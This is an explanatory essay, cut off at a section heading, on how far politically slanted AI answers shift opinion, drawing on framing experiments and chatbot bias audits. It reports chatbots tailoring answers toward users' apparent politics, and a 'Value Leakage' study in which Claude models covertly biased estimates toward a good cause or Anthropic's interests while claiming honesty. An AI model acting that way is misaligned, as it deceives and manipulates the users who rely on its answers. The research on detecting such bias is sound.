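# How far slanted AI answers shift people's opinions: estimating the effect

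## What framing is and how a shift in opinion is measured

Framing is the choice of what to stress, what to leave out, which words to use and what to put first when describing an issue. A framing effect is the difference this choice makes to the opinions of people who read or hear the description. Psychologists and political scientists have measured the framing effects of news stories, campaign messages and survey questions for decades. AI assistants' answers to political questions are also framed, because any answer has to put something first and leave something out.

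Suppose two people ask an assistant whether their city should cap rents. Both answers contain the same two facts: a cap lets sitting tenants stay in their homes for longer, and some landlords respond by taking flats off the rental market. One answer opens with three sentences on the tenants and mentions the lost flats in a closing clause. The other does the reverse. Each answer has a slant, or framing asymmetry, which is a difference in emphasis, wording, order or omission that favours one side of an issue without stating anything false. Now suppose a thousand people read each answer and then say whether they support the cap. A gap of twenty percentage points between the two groups would be alarming, while a gap of half a point would hardly matter outside a very close vote.

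### Equivalency frames and emphasis frames

In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) distinguished two kinds of frame that earlier writers had often treated as one. An equivalency frame is one of two logically identical wordings, such as 90% employment and 10% unemployment, so anyone who accepts one must accept the other. An emphasis frame stresses one relevant consideration over others, such as free speech over public safety. Two emphasis frames do not mean the same thing, so a person can respond differently to them without contradiction.

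*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known equivalency experiment. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% of them chose the first programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die for certain under the first, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme.

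Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people judge risky choices. In this theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so most people choose the certain option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so most people gamble. The wording changes only the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman thought a rational person's choice should not reverse with the wording, just as the relative height of two mountains should not reverse when the viewer moves.

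The standard study of emphasis frames concerns attitudes to the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist organisation. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed participants one of two local television news stories about a Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. A second experiment, which used a simulated electronic news service instead of television, gave the same result.

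The rent answers resemble the Klan stories far more than the disease problem. An assistant's answer will sometimes involve a choice between equivalent wordings, but most of what could make it lean is which considerations get the space and which come early. Order can count as emphasis too. In a survey from around 1950 that Druckman discusses, 36% of Americans agreed that the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters to send home the news as they saw it. The figure rose to 73% among people who had first been asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters. Druckman classes this as closer to an emphasis effect, because the earlier question brought to mind a norm of fairness that the later question alone did not. Because the question order introduced this new consideration, the 37-point jump is a poor guide to what happens when an answer merely lists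 one side's case before the other's.

### Three ways a frame could work

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms for emphasis effects. The first is availability, which is whether a reader has a consideration in memory at all. Someone who has never heard that landlords may withdraw flats under a rent cap cannot weigh that possibility until an answer mentions it. The second is accessibility, which is how readily a stored consideration comes to mind. Recent or frequent mention makes it easier to recall, and it then weighs more in the reader's judgement without the reader deciding to give it weight. The third is applicability, which is whether the reader, on thinking about the consideration, regards it as relevant and important to the issue. In this case, the frame changes a judgement that the reader makes more or less deliberately.

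For a long time, many political scientists assumed that framing worked through accessibility. They relied on experiments such as one from 1977 by the psychologists Higgins, Rholes and Jones, which Druckman describes. Participants memorised either flattering trait words (adventurous, self-confident) or unflattering ones (reckless, stubborn) in what looked like a separate task. They then read about a person who had driven in a demolition derby and rarely changed his mind. Those who had memorised the flattering words judged him more kindly. But nobody in the experiment heard a speaker discuss an issue, and Druckman objects that results about word lists offer no direct evidence about political frames.

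Nelson and colleagues tested this directly in the Klan study by measuring how accessible the ideas of free speech and public order were to participants, and how important participants thought public order was. The frames changed perceived importance but not accessibility. This result favours applicability, and Druckman cites further experiments by the same group that also support it. The evidence doesn't settle the question for every issue, since a crude measure of accessibility could miss a real change.

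Whose opinions shift should depend on the mechanism. If a slanted answer works through availability, it should shift opinions most on unfamiliar issues and very little on abortion or gun control, where nearly everyone has heard both sides. If it works through applicability, readers can consider the emphasis and reject it. Readers would be more or less unable to resist only if the effect came purely from accessibility.

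### Arbitrary preferences or a sensible response

Researchers have long disputed what framing effects reveal about the people who show them. Druckman set two minimum requirements for competent citizens, which are that their preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of a description and should not be the product of manipulation by politicians or the media. Equivalency effects violate the first requirement. If a voter backs an economic programme when told it would bring 90% employment but opposes it when told it would bring 10% unemployment, nobody can tell whether that voter supports it, and a government that wants to follow public opinion has no clear preference to follow. The political scientist Larry Bartels, whom Druckman quotes, saw little reason to think that even well-informed opinions were immune to these effects.

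Emphasis effects are easier to defend. A person who turns against a Klan rally after thinking about public safety has changed position for a respectable reason. Manipulation is still a worry, but much of that worry assumes that emphasis works through accessibility, with people automatically adopting whatever considerations come to mind. In that case, whoever controls the messages controls the opinions. That control is much looser if people weigh the considerations, as the Klan participants seem to have done.

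Druckman also doubted that equivalency effects are as common as their fame suggests. The disease problem produces one of the strongest framing effects on record, so it is a bad guide to the average. Such effects tend to shrink when people hold strong views on the issue, and tend to disappear when people have to give a reason for their choice. In one study, the effect appeared when the task was called medical research but not when the same task was called statistical research. In Druckman's own experiment with students, 68% took the certain option under the wording about lives saved and 24% under the wording about deaths, a gap of 44 points. When the programmes carried party names, the gap fell to 15 points where the student's own party offered the certain option and to 11 where the opposing party did. He concluded that the evidence showed isolated cases of incompetence rather than a general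 failure, though he allowed that people who follow a party label may just be depending on the party instead of the wording.

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) go further in a more recent review, *The Psychology of Framing*. They argue that framing is unavoidable, since every message must take one form and not another, and that framing effects are a sensible response to messages that convey different information. On this view, listeners can learn something from how a speaker chooses to describe a plan. A colleague who describes it by the lives it saves, for example, probably favours it. Even the two versions of the disease problem may not be equivalent. The statement that a programme will save 200 people doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader who takes it to mean "at least 200" is choosing between different options from a reader who is told that 400 will die.

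This argument is persuasive when the speaker is a person whose emphasis reflects knowledge or a recognisable point of view, but less so when it is an AI assistant. If the lean in an assistant's answer is a by-product of training data or tuning, the emphasis may be a poor guide to what matters most. Readers who rely on it would be making a reasonable inference but could still reach the wrong conclusion. The dispute affects whether a shift in opinion should be called harm, not how large the shift is.

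### What to keep apart from slant

Several other kinds of influence look like framing, and an effect size measured for one of them does not carry over to the rest. New information is the hardest to separate from framing. In surveys, Americans favour more government help for "poor people" but oppose it for "people on welfare". Some researchers have called this a pure wording effect, but Druckman points out that many poor people are not on welfare, so the two questions may concern different groups. Omission creates the same difficulty for AI answers. If one of the rent answers left out the lost flats, its readers would differ from the other readers in what they knew as well as in what they had been led to stress. Omission still counts as slant on the definition above, but an experiment that uses it measures emphasis and information together, and the measured effect will probably be larger than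 that of emphasis alone.

The definition excludes false claims, because a fact-check can catch them, while a slanted answer would pass. It also excludes open argument. Readers can tell that a text urging them to vote for the rent cap is meant to persuade, so they can discount it or argue back, whereas a lopsided summary looks like a summary. Open argument also allows more ways to persuade, such as piling up evidence and answering objections. Only experiments can settle which of these differences matters more for the size of the effect.

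Latent slant is the slant in a model's default answers, which no user asked for, while prompted slant appears when someone instructs the model to favour a side. Researchers can make prompted slant as strong as they like, which is convenient in an experiment. But an effect measured with strongly slanted text applies to everyday answers only if those answers are about as slanted.

### Scale points, Cohen's d and percentage points

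A typical framing experiment randomly assigns people to read one of two versions of a text, then asks everyone the same question. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the text. Researchers report that difference in three units, and confusing them can easily make a small effect look large.

The most direct unit is the scale point. Suppose people rate their support for the rent cap from 1 to 7, and the groups average 4.25 and 4.00. The effect is a quarter of a scale point. This number means little without knowing how widely the answers spread, and it cannot be compared with a result on a scale from 0 to 100. Cohen's d deals with both problems. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, which is a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average:

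d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 1.8 scale points, the quarter-point difference gives d = 0.25 / 1.8, or about 0.14.

Voters and journalists think in percentage points of support, and converting d to this unit requires an assumption about how opinion is distributed. The conversion here assumes that opinion on the rent cap follows a bell curve from firm opposition to firm support, and that people above a cut-off say yes. When the public is evenly split, the cut-off is at the peak of the curve. If a frame moves everyone by d standard deviations, the share of people who cross the cut-off is a thin slice of the curve, roughly its width, d, times the curve's height at that point, which is about 0.40 for a standard bell curve. An effect of d = 0.05 therefore comes to 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points of support, and d = 0.14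 comes to about 5.6.

Away from an even split the curve is lower and fewer people stand near the cut-off, so the same d changes fewer answers:

| Cohen's d | Shift on a 1–7 scale (standard deviation 1.8) | Rise in support from 50% | Rise in support from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 scale points | 2.0 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| 0.07 | 0.13 scale points | 2.8 percentage points | 1.9 percentage points |
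| 0.14 | 0.25 scale points | 5.6 percentage points | 3.7 percentage points |

Applying the same method in reverse to the 50-point gap in the disease problem gives a d of about 1.4, ten times the largest value in the table.

Some researchers record only yes-or-no answers and calculate d directly from them. The standard deviation of an evenly split yes-or-no answer is 0.5, so in that case d = 0.14 means 7 percentage points rather than 5.6. All of these figures are also averages. A 2-point rise in support means that, on balance, 2 more people in every 100 answered in favor. Everyone's opinion may have moved slightly, or a few people's may have moved a lot while most people's did not move at all.

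### Compared with what

An effect size also depends on what the slanted text is compared with. Tversky and Kahneman compared two opposed wordings, and the first Klan experiment compared two opposed news stories. Researchers can instead compare each slanted version separately with a neutral baseline, either a balanced text or a control group.

Suppose that, compared with a balanced answer, an answer that favours tenants raises average support for the rent cap by a, and one that favours landlords lowers it by b. The gap between the two slanted answers is then a + b. If the frames are about equally strong, the gap is about 2a, twice the effect of either answer against the balanced one. A difference of d = 0.14 between opposed frames would then imply about 0.07 for one slanted answer against a neutral one. In an evenly divided city, support would be 50% after the balanced answer, 52.8% after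 the answer that favours tenants and 47.2% after the one that favours landlords. The effect could accurately be reported as 5.6 points if the slanted answers are compared with each other, or 2.8 points if either is compared with the balanced answer.

Halving the gap is only a rule of thumb, because the balanced text may not fall in the middle. If the city's newspapers have been running stories about lost flats for months, the landlords' frame may shift opinion little further, and nearly the whole gap could come from the tenants' frame. The disease problem has no neutral version, so its 50-point gap doesn't show how much each wording contributed. Control groups that read nothing create a different problem, because even a perfectly balanced answer contains facts, and facts can shift opinion by themselves.

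The right comparison depends on the claim. If the worry is that half the public uses a left-leaning assistant and the other half a right-leaning one, the relevant figure is the gap in opinion between people shown opposed frames. The more common complaint is that a single assistant leans one way when it should be balanced. Testing that complaint requires a comparison with a neutral answer, and a figure taken from opposed frames has to be halved before it applies.

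## Measuring how slanted AI answers are

An estimate of how far slanted AI answers shift opinion has to start with the answers people actually receive, because the texts used in experiments may be far more slanted. The slant of those answers is hard to measure, and people who tested the same companies' chatbots in 2026 got very different results.

Much of the disagreement comes from choices the testers made before asking any questions. A tester has to choose a neutral baseline, who or what will rate the answers (usually members of the public or other AI models), and where to collect them. The cheapest way to collect answers is through the developer interface, or API, which lets a program send a model thousands of questions. Ordinary users instead use a consumer product such as ChatGPT, which adds the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as web search, and often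 a memory of earlier conversations.

### An audit inside people's own accounts

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) came closest to measuring the answers people receive. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit conducted with 160 American ChatGPT users between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. They lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party and how they meant to vote, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's account. These included questions about where the Senate candidates stood on an issue or how tariffs had affected the country, as well as direct requests for advice on whom to vote for.

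ChatGPT answered each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told which answers drew on memory. Turning memory on moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. CITP found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasised.

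Repeating the questions made it possible to account for chance variation in ChatGPT's answers. Two answers will differ a little in slant even if memory is off for both. The difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than this background variation, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. CITP presents the result as more partisan slant in personalised answers, but this difference shows only that memory changes the slant. The direction of the change comes from the 0.10 figure.

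These standard deviations describe the spread of ratings across answers, whereas Cohen's d in a framing experiment is measured against the spread of opinions across people. A move of 0.10 here therefore does not mean that anyone's opinion moved by d = 0.10. If 0.12 standard deviations is about 0.1 points, one standard deviation is about 0.8 points, and the move towards the user's party is about 0.08 points on a scale six points long, which few readers would notice.

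CITP calls the analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The result on users' own parties is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but it is based on four days of data from 160 people who agreed to install the extension. The baseline isn't completely free of personalisation, because a model often has access to a user's full name and general location even with memory off. The most important limitation for the estimate is that the analysis compares ChatGPT with memory on to ChatGPT with memory off, so any lean that every user receives cancels out.

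### Why the Washington Post found so much more

The *Washington Post* tested six models for a common political lean by asking them political questions and classifying their arguments as left- or right-leaning. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab describes as built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

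The two results can both be right. For example, every ChatGPT answer might rate −1 on the Princeton scale with memory off, a clear lean towards the Democrats. With memory on, answers to a typical Democrat would then rate about −1.08 and answers to a typical Republican about −0.92. CITP would report the same tiny shift, and a newspaper counting left-leaning answers would find that nearly all of them leaned left.

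Differences in procedure widen the gap further. According to the summary in AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the *Post* queried the models through APIs, without personalisation, and limited each answer to 30 words. That leaves room for one argument or two very short ones. The limit can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini fitted both sides into nearly all of its answers. But some models may present only one side under a tight limit and both at normal length, and ChatGPT's users rarely impose such a limit.

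The questions differed too. A question about where two Senate candidates stand calls for a description of both, while a question about taxing the wealthy or abolishing the death penalty invites an opinion. Counting one-sided answers also treats a mild preference the same as a diatribe, and counts any answer that mentions both sides as balanced. Both of the rent answers described earlier would count as balanced, because each mentions the benefit to tenants and the loss of flats. The *Post*'s measure could therefore overstate the slant of full-length answers in one respect and miss much of it in another.

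Arya's results show how much a measured slant can depend on the form of the question. In the *Post*'s test, it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had given Arya and six other chatbots two political quizzes with fixed answer options, and its *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question. Different versions of the model may account for part of the reversal. But picking "strongly agree" from a list is also a different task from writing an argument, and Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the quiz questions when Brookings repeated them.

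Grok's results are no more stable. Brookings found that it had moved right on the Political Compass Test, but the Pew Research Center's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". In May 2026 a group of researchers put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted left. The same article gives a headline failure rate of 90% for answers about elections, counting failures on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That rate would badly mislead anyone estimating slant, because it would include an answer that named the wrong candidate but leaned neither way.

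The *Post* judged answers against an outside standard, which is the right kind of baseline for detecting a lean that every user receives. CITP's answers were much closer to what people read. The estimate needs to combine the two by rating full-length answers from people's own accounts against an outside standard.

### Answers that vary with the user and the date

Using a single figure for "ChatGPT's slant" also means assuming that everyone gets much the same answer and that it stays the same over time. A large study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives reason to doubt both assumptions. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) combined 573 questions with 22 variations on how to ask them, producing 12,606 prompts. They put these to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They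 collected 16 million responses, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

Some variations added a line such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Every model's answers changed to some extent. Gemini models were the most sensitive, followed by Claude and then GPT. Answers also drifted over the months and sometimes changed abruptly, in some cases without any announced update. An audit of a single week one autumn may therefore be out of date by the next autumn. The models in the study are already out of date, since they were all released before July 2024.

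The MIT team also asked the models which candidates best fitted various adjectives. The models most often linked Donald Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and often linked Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". Nobody knows how often a neutral model would call a candidate divisive, so these links can't be read directly as a measure of slant. GPT models refused such questions most often and Gemini models least, so comparing them partly means comparing answers to different sets of questions. The models' answers to exit-poll questions were also inconsistent. When the team used them to work out which candidate's voters a model treated as more typical of the whole electorate, some questions implied a Harris win and others a Trump win.

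Cen and colleagues didn't expect real users to announce their party in this way. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes a more natural test, in which AI-simulated users with various political personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok over several turns about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without stating their ideology. Both chatbots adapted their answers to the user's apparent views. Princeton's CITP then found the same tendency with real people and real histories. Because tests with three quite different designs all show answers shifting towards the user's views, the effect is hard to dismiss as an artefact. However, only the CITP figure comes from ordinary accounts, and it is small.

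### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish measurements of political bias, with much lower figures than the *Post*'s. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. An AI grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: asymmetric coverage, dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and refusing without good reason. Asymmetric coverage, which is close to slant as defined here, was among the three most common. The worst overall score for an older model was 0.138, and GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was greatest on charged questions, especially charged liberal ones.

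OpenAI reported that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, the biased answers could make up as much as 1% of the political ones. If one in a thousand did, they could make up as much as 10%. The test also left out behaviour tied to web search, where the choice of sources could add slant.

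Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) pairs requests from opposing sides, such as requests for essays defending Democratic and Republican healthcare policy, and uses an AI grader to check whether the model helped both sides equally well. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The scores aren't fully comparable, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt and the others ran with one.

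In September 2026 Anthropic reported a newer result in the system card (a safety and performance document) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model. Through the API without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from fairer handling of requests for funny stories with a political point and for attempts to persuade the user. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, Fable 5.1 did about as well as other recent Claude models.

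These results are mostly about prompted slant. A model that writes an equally forceful one-sided essay for whoever asks will score very well, though each reader sees only one side. In the 2025 test, Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its responses. That is reasonable when the user has asked for a persuasive essay, but it means that a score of 94% or 98% is not evidence that the same share of ordinary answers is balanced. An ordinary question, such as whether the city should cap rents, has no opposing request to compare it with.

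Brookings objects that the companies' tests lack transparency, so outsiders can't tell whether developers could game them. The objection applies more to OpenAI, which gave little detail on how it developed its questions, than to Anthropic, which released its dataset and grading instructions. But both companies chose the definition used to judge their own models, and results from an outside group using the same definition would be more convincing.

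### People and AI models as raters

The public can grade answers for slant instead of an AI. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, with OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral. According to an account from Stanford's business school, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The agreement between parties is good evidence that something in the text prompted the ratings, not just Republican suspicion of technology companies.

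People rate the slant they notice, though, and that can differ from the slant in the text. Readers may call a plain fact left-leaning if Democrats mention it more often. They may also fail to notice what an answer leaves out. In the study, a one-line instruction to be neutral made answers look less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. A model tested through the API may therefore look more slanted than the same model in a product whose system prompt includes a neutrality instruction.

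AI judges are cheaper and more consistent than human graders. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of the paired answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of them, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. But judges trained on similar text can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classed neutral articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge that made these errors would exaggerate a left slant and overlook a right one. The usual worry is the opposite, that left-leaning judges mistake left-leaning text for neutral.

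How much a bias in the judges' ratings matters depends on what the answers are compared with. If CITP's judges rated every answer half a point too far left, the error would cancel out when the researchers compared answers with and without memory. If they compared the answers with an outside standard instead, the result would be off by the full half point.

### Bias that one answer cannot reveal

Every method so far assumes that a rater who reads an answer carefully can see its lean. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Value Leakage* (July 2026) that this assumption can fail. They define value leakage as a model's own values influencing an answer against the user's wishes, and call it covert if someone who took the model's text at face value would think the answer unbiased. To test for it, they change one detail of a prompt that should make no difference and compare many answers to each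 version.

In one task, a user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that benefited the good cause. In one run, where the good cause would benefit from any estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Its summarised reasoning contained repeated assurances that the estimate was honest. In a more realistic task, models estimated the chance that the AI boom would collapse. Claude models gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

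This influence is visible only in the comparison, because a 20% chance of a collapse is as defensible as a 25% chance. The researchers also found that AI judges can be biased. They had coding agents grade responses that all came from the same model but were labeled with different models' names, and every agent gave higher marks to responses labeled with the more capable model's name. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

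None of these tasks concerns party politics, and Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases as small. They also developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results shouldn't be used to rank companies. Researchers could easily apply the method to politics, for example by changing only which party proposed a rent cap in a question. It would still miss a slant that was equally strong in both versions of the question.

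### Choosing what counts as neutral

Each of these tests has its own idea of an unslanted answer, and so its own blind spot.

| Test | What counts as unslanted | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CITP | The answer the same user gets with memory off | A lean in every user's answers |
| *Washington Post* | Arguments from both sides | Unequal space or order within a two-sided answer |
| Polarization Research Lab | An answer that raters see as favouring neither party | Omissions that readers don't notice |
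| OpenAI | A low score on the company's list of five faults | Any lean the grader shares |
| Anthropic | Equal help for opposing requests | A lean in answers to plain questions |
| Betley and colleagues | The same answer when an irrelevant detail changes | A lean that the detail doesn't affect |

Further testing can't show which definition of neutrality is correct, because the definitions express different ideas of fairness. Brookings notes that none is widely accepted across disciplines, and that many critics think true neutrality is impossible. Even a moderate answer expresses a position. One possible approach is to measure slant against public opinion. The Decoder points out that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades. But a majority can be wrong about a fact, and answers that followed the polls would have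 to change whenever the polls did.

Equal treatment of both sides has the opposite weakness. An answer that gives vaccine safety and vaccine danger the same number of sentences looks balanced but misrepresents the evidence. The Decoder raises this objection to the *Post*'s left-right sorting, since some of the right-leaning positions on the *Post*'s list conflict with scientific consensus. The objection works for vaccine safety, where answers can be checked against a body of evidence, but much less well for the death penalty, where people can agree on every fact and still disagree about punishment. Many political questions involve both facts and values. A debate about rent caps, for example, includes the factual question of whether they shrink the supply of flats and a value judgment about how much weight sitting tenants deserve.

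A fair audit would therefore have to rate separately whether factual claims get space in proportion to the evidence and whether competing values get a comparable hearing. None of the tests here does this. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

### A rating is not an effect

Reports on these tests often go from describing the answers to suggesting effects on voters. For example, *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) covered the *Post*'s test, which involved no voters. A left-only answer may change nobody's mind if its readers already agree with it or tend to check what they read. A barely perceptible omission might have more effect, because readers see nothing to dispute.

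To use a persuasion experiment to estimate the effect of everyday AI answers, the slant of both must be rated on the same scale. If judges using the −3 to +3 scale rated the experiment's texts 2 points from neutral and everyday answers half a point, the experiment's texts would be four times as slanted. One could then divide the experiment's effect by four, assuming that opinion responds in proportion to slant, which is unproven. Without ratings of both on the same scale, a rating of −1 could correspond to a shift of several percentage points or to none.

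## Taking a starting figure from framing experiments

To estimate the effect of slant in everyday AI answers, we need a starting figure from experiments that we can scale down. The broadest source is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier experiments. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing with 64,083 participants. On average, frames shifted attitudes by d = 0.41, emotions by 0.47 and behaviour by 0.11. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, so the effects on attitudes and emotions are close to medium.

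In an evenly divided city, an attitude effect of 0.41 would mean about 58% support for a rent cap among people who saw one frame and 42% among people who saw the opposite one. A gap that wide would decide most referendums if it carried over to votes, but the figure for behaviour suggests that it would not. That figure falls to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, after one correction for publication bias (the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones).

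Berk (2024), in *Framing and Voting*, found a similar gap between effects on attitudes and effects on voting in Germany. Participants read about a proposed policy, such as a wealth tax or a motorway speed limit, together with an argument for or against it. The arguments shifted attitudes to the policies moderately. But an argument that suited a party's position raised people's stated propensity to vote for that party by only 0.7 points, with a standard error of 1.4, so chance could easily explain the increase. By comparison, people rated their propensity to vote for their own party about 52 points higher than for other parties. A voter's view of one policy is only a small part of their choice of party, so a real change in attitudes can have almost no effect on an election. The starting figure therefore has to be for attitudes, and applying it to votes requires further evidence.

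### Why a slanted answer should start nearer 0.2

The figure of 0.41 is the difference between people who saw a positive frame and people who saw a negative one. Half of that, about d = 0.2, is the starting figure for the effect of one slanted answer compared with a balanced one. In the evenly divided city, a slanted answer would then raise support for the rent cap from 50% to 58%.

Halving the 0.41 assumes that the two frames shift opinion equally, and they may not. *Trusting the Facts* (Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues, 2022) confirmed in a survey experiment that people tend to judge negatively framed statistics truer than positively framed ones, although the size of the bias depended on what people already thought about the issue. If negative frames shifted opinion twice as far, the 0.41 would divide into about 0.27 for an answer that dwelt on the lost flats and 0.14 for one that dwelt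 on the tenants. The average would still be about 0.2, so halving gives a fair starting point for slant in general, but it could be well off for a particular answer.

Amsalem and Zoizner also report d = 0.18 for competitive framing, in which people see frames from both sides, at once or in sequence. This figure and the 0.41 have different baselines, so they don't show that competition more than halves a frame's effect. The 0.18 is the difference between people who saw competing frames and a control group, while the 0.41 is the difference between people who saw one frame and people who saw the opposing frame. Against a neutral baseline, a single frame has an effect of about 0.2, which is barely different from 0.18.

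Competition may still make a difference. If two equally strong frames cancelled out, people who saw both would have the same average opinion as the control group, and the effect would be zero. An effect of 0.18 could mean that one frame in each pair was usually stronger, or that people learned something from the pair that the control group didn't know. To find out how much competition weakens a frame, researchers have to measure that frame's effect on the same issue with and without a rival, rather than compare two averages from different sets of experiments.

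### How far to trust the average

The results of the experiments in Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis vary far more than chance would explain. Its I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies instead of sampling error, was 87%. The experiments used different issues, frames and questions, so even a perfectly accurate average would be a poor prediction for any one of them.

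*Effect sizes in political science*, an analysis of 33 political meta-analyses, includes 408 effects from Amsalem and Zoizner's data, reported as correlations. After conversion to Cohen's d, a quarter of them are below 0.12, half are below 0.26 and a quarter are above 0.49. The 408 effects probably mix attitudes with emotions and behaviour, and the analysis ignores their direction, so the median of 0.26 isn't directly comparable with 0.41. But it does suggest that a minority of large effects raise the average above the effect of a typical frame. If most of these effects come from comparing opposed frames, halving the median gives about 0.13 for one frame against a neutral text.

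Publication bias is another reason to suspect that 0.41 is too high. Across the 6,726 effects in the 33 meta-analyses, effects from larger samples tended to be smaller (a correlation of −0.31). Half the effects came from samples of about 300 people or fewer, and only 9.7% had samples large enough to detect a small effect reliably. Results vary more in small studies, so if researchers publish mainly the impressive results, published small studies will tend to show larger effects than published large ones. The correlation doesn't prove publication bias, since researchers may also choose small samples when they have good reason to expect a large effect.

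How much this could inflate an average depends on the size of the true effect and of the samples. In an extreme case, journals would print only statistically significant results in the expected direction. A study that divides 300 people into two groups needs a result of about d = 0.23 to reach significance. If the true effect were 0.10, only about one study in seven would reach that level, and the printed results would average about 0.28. If the true effect were 0.40, nearly every study would reach it, and the printed average would be about 0.42. With only 100 people per study, the printed average for a true effect of 0.10 would rise to about 0.48.

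An average of 0.41 could therefore come from powerful frames, or from weak frames in small studies with severe selection. The truth is probably between the two. The experiments Amsalem and Zoizner collected had about 460 participants each on average, and journals do print some null results, so the second explanation is unlikely to hold for the whole collection. But an experiment with several frames splits its participants into several small groups, and researchers who ask many questions can choose which answers to report. This evidence doesn't give an exact correction for attitudes, but it is a reason to treat 0.2 as the top of a starting range, not the middle.

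### What larger and repeated studies add

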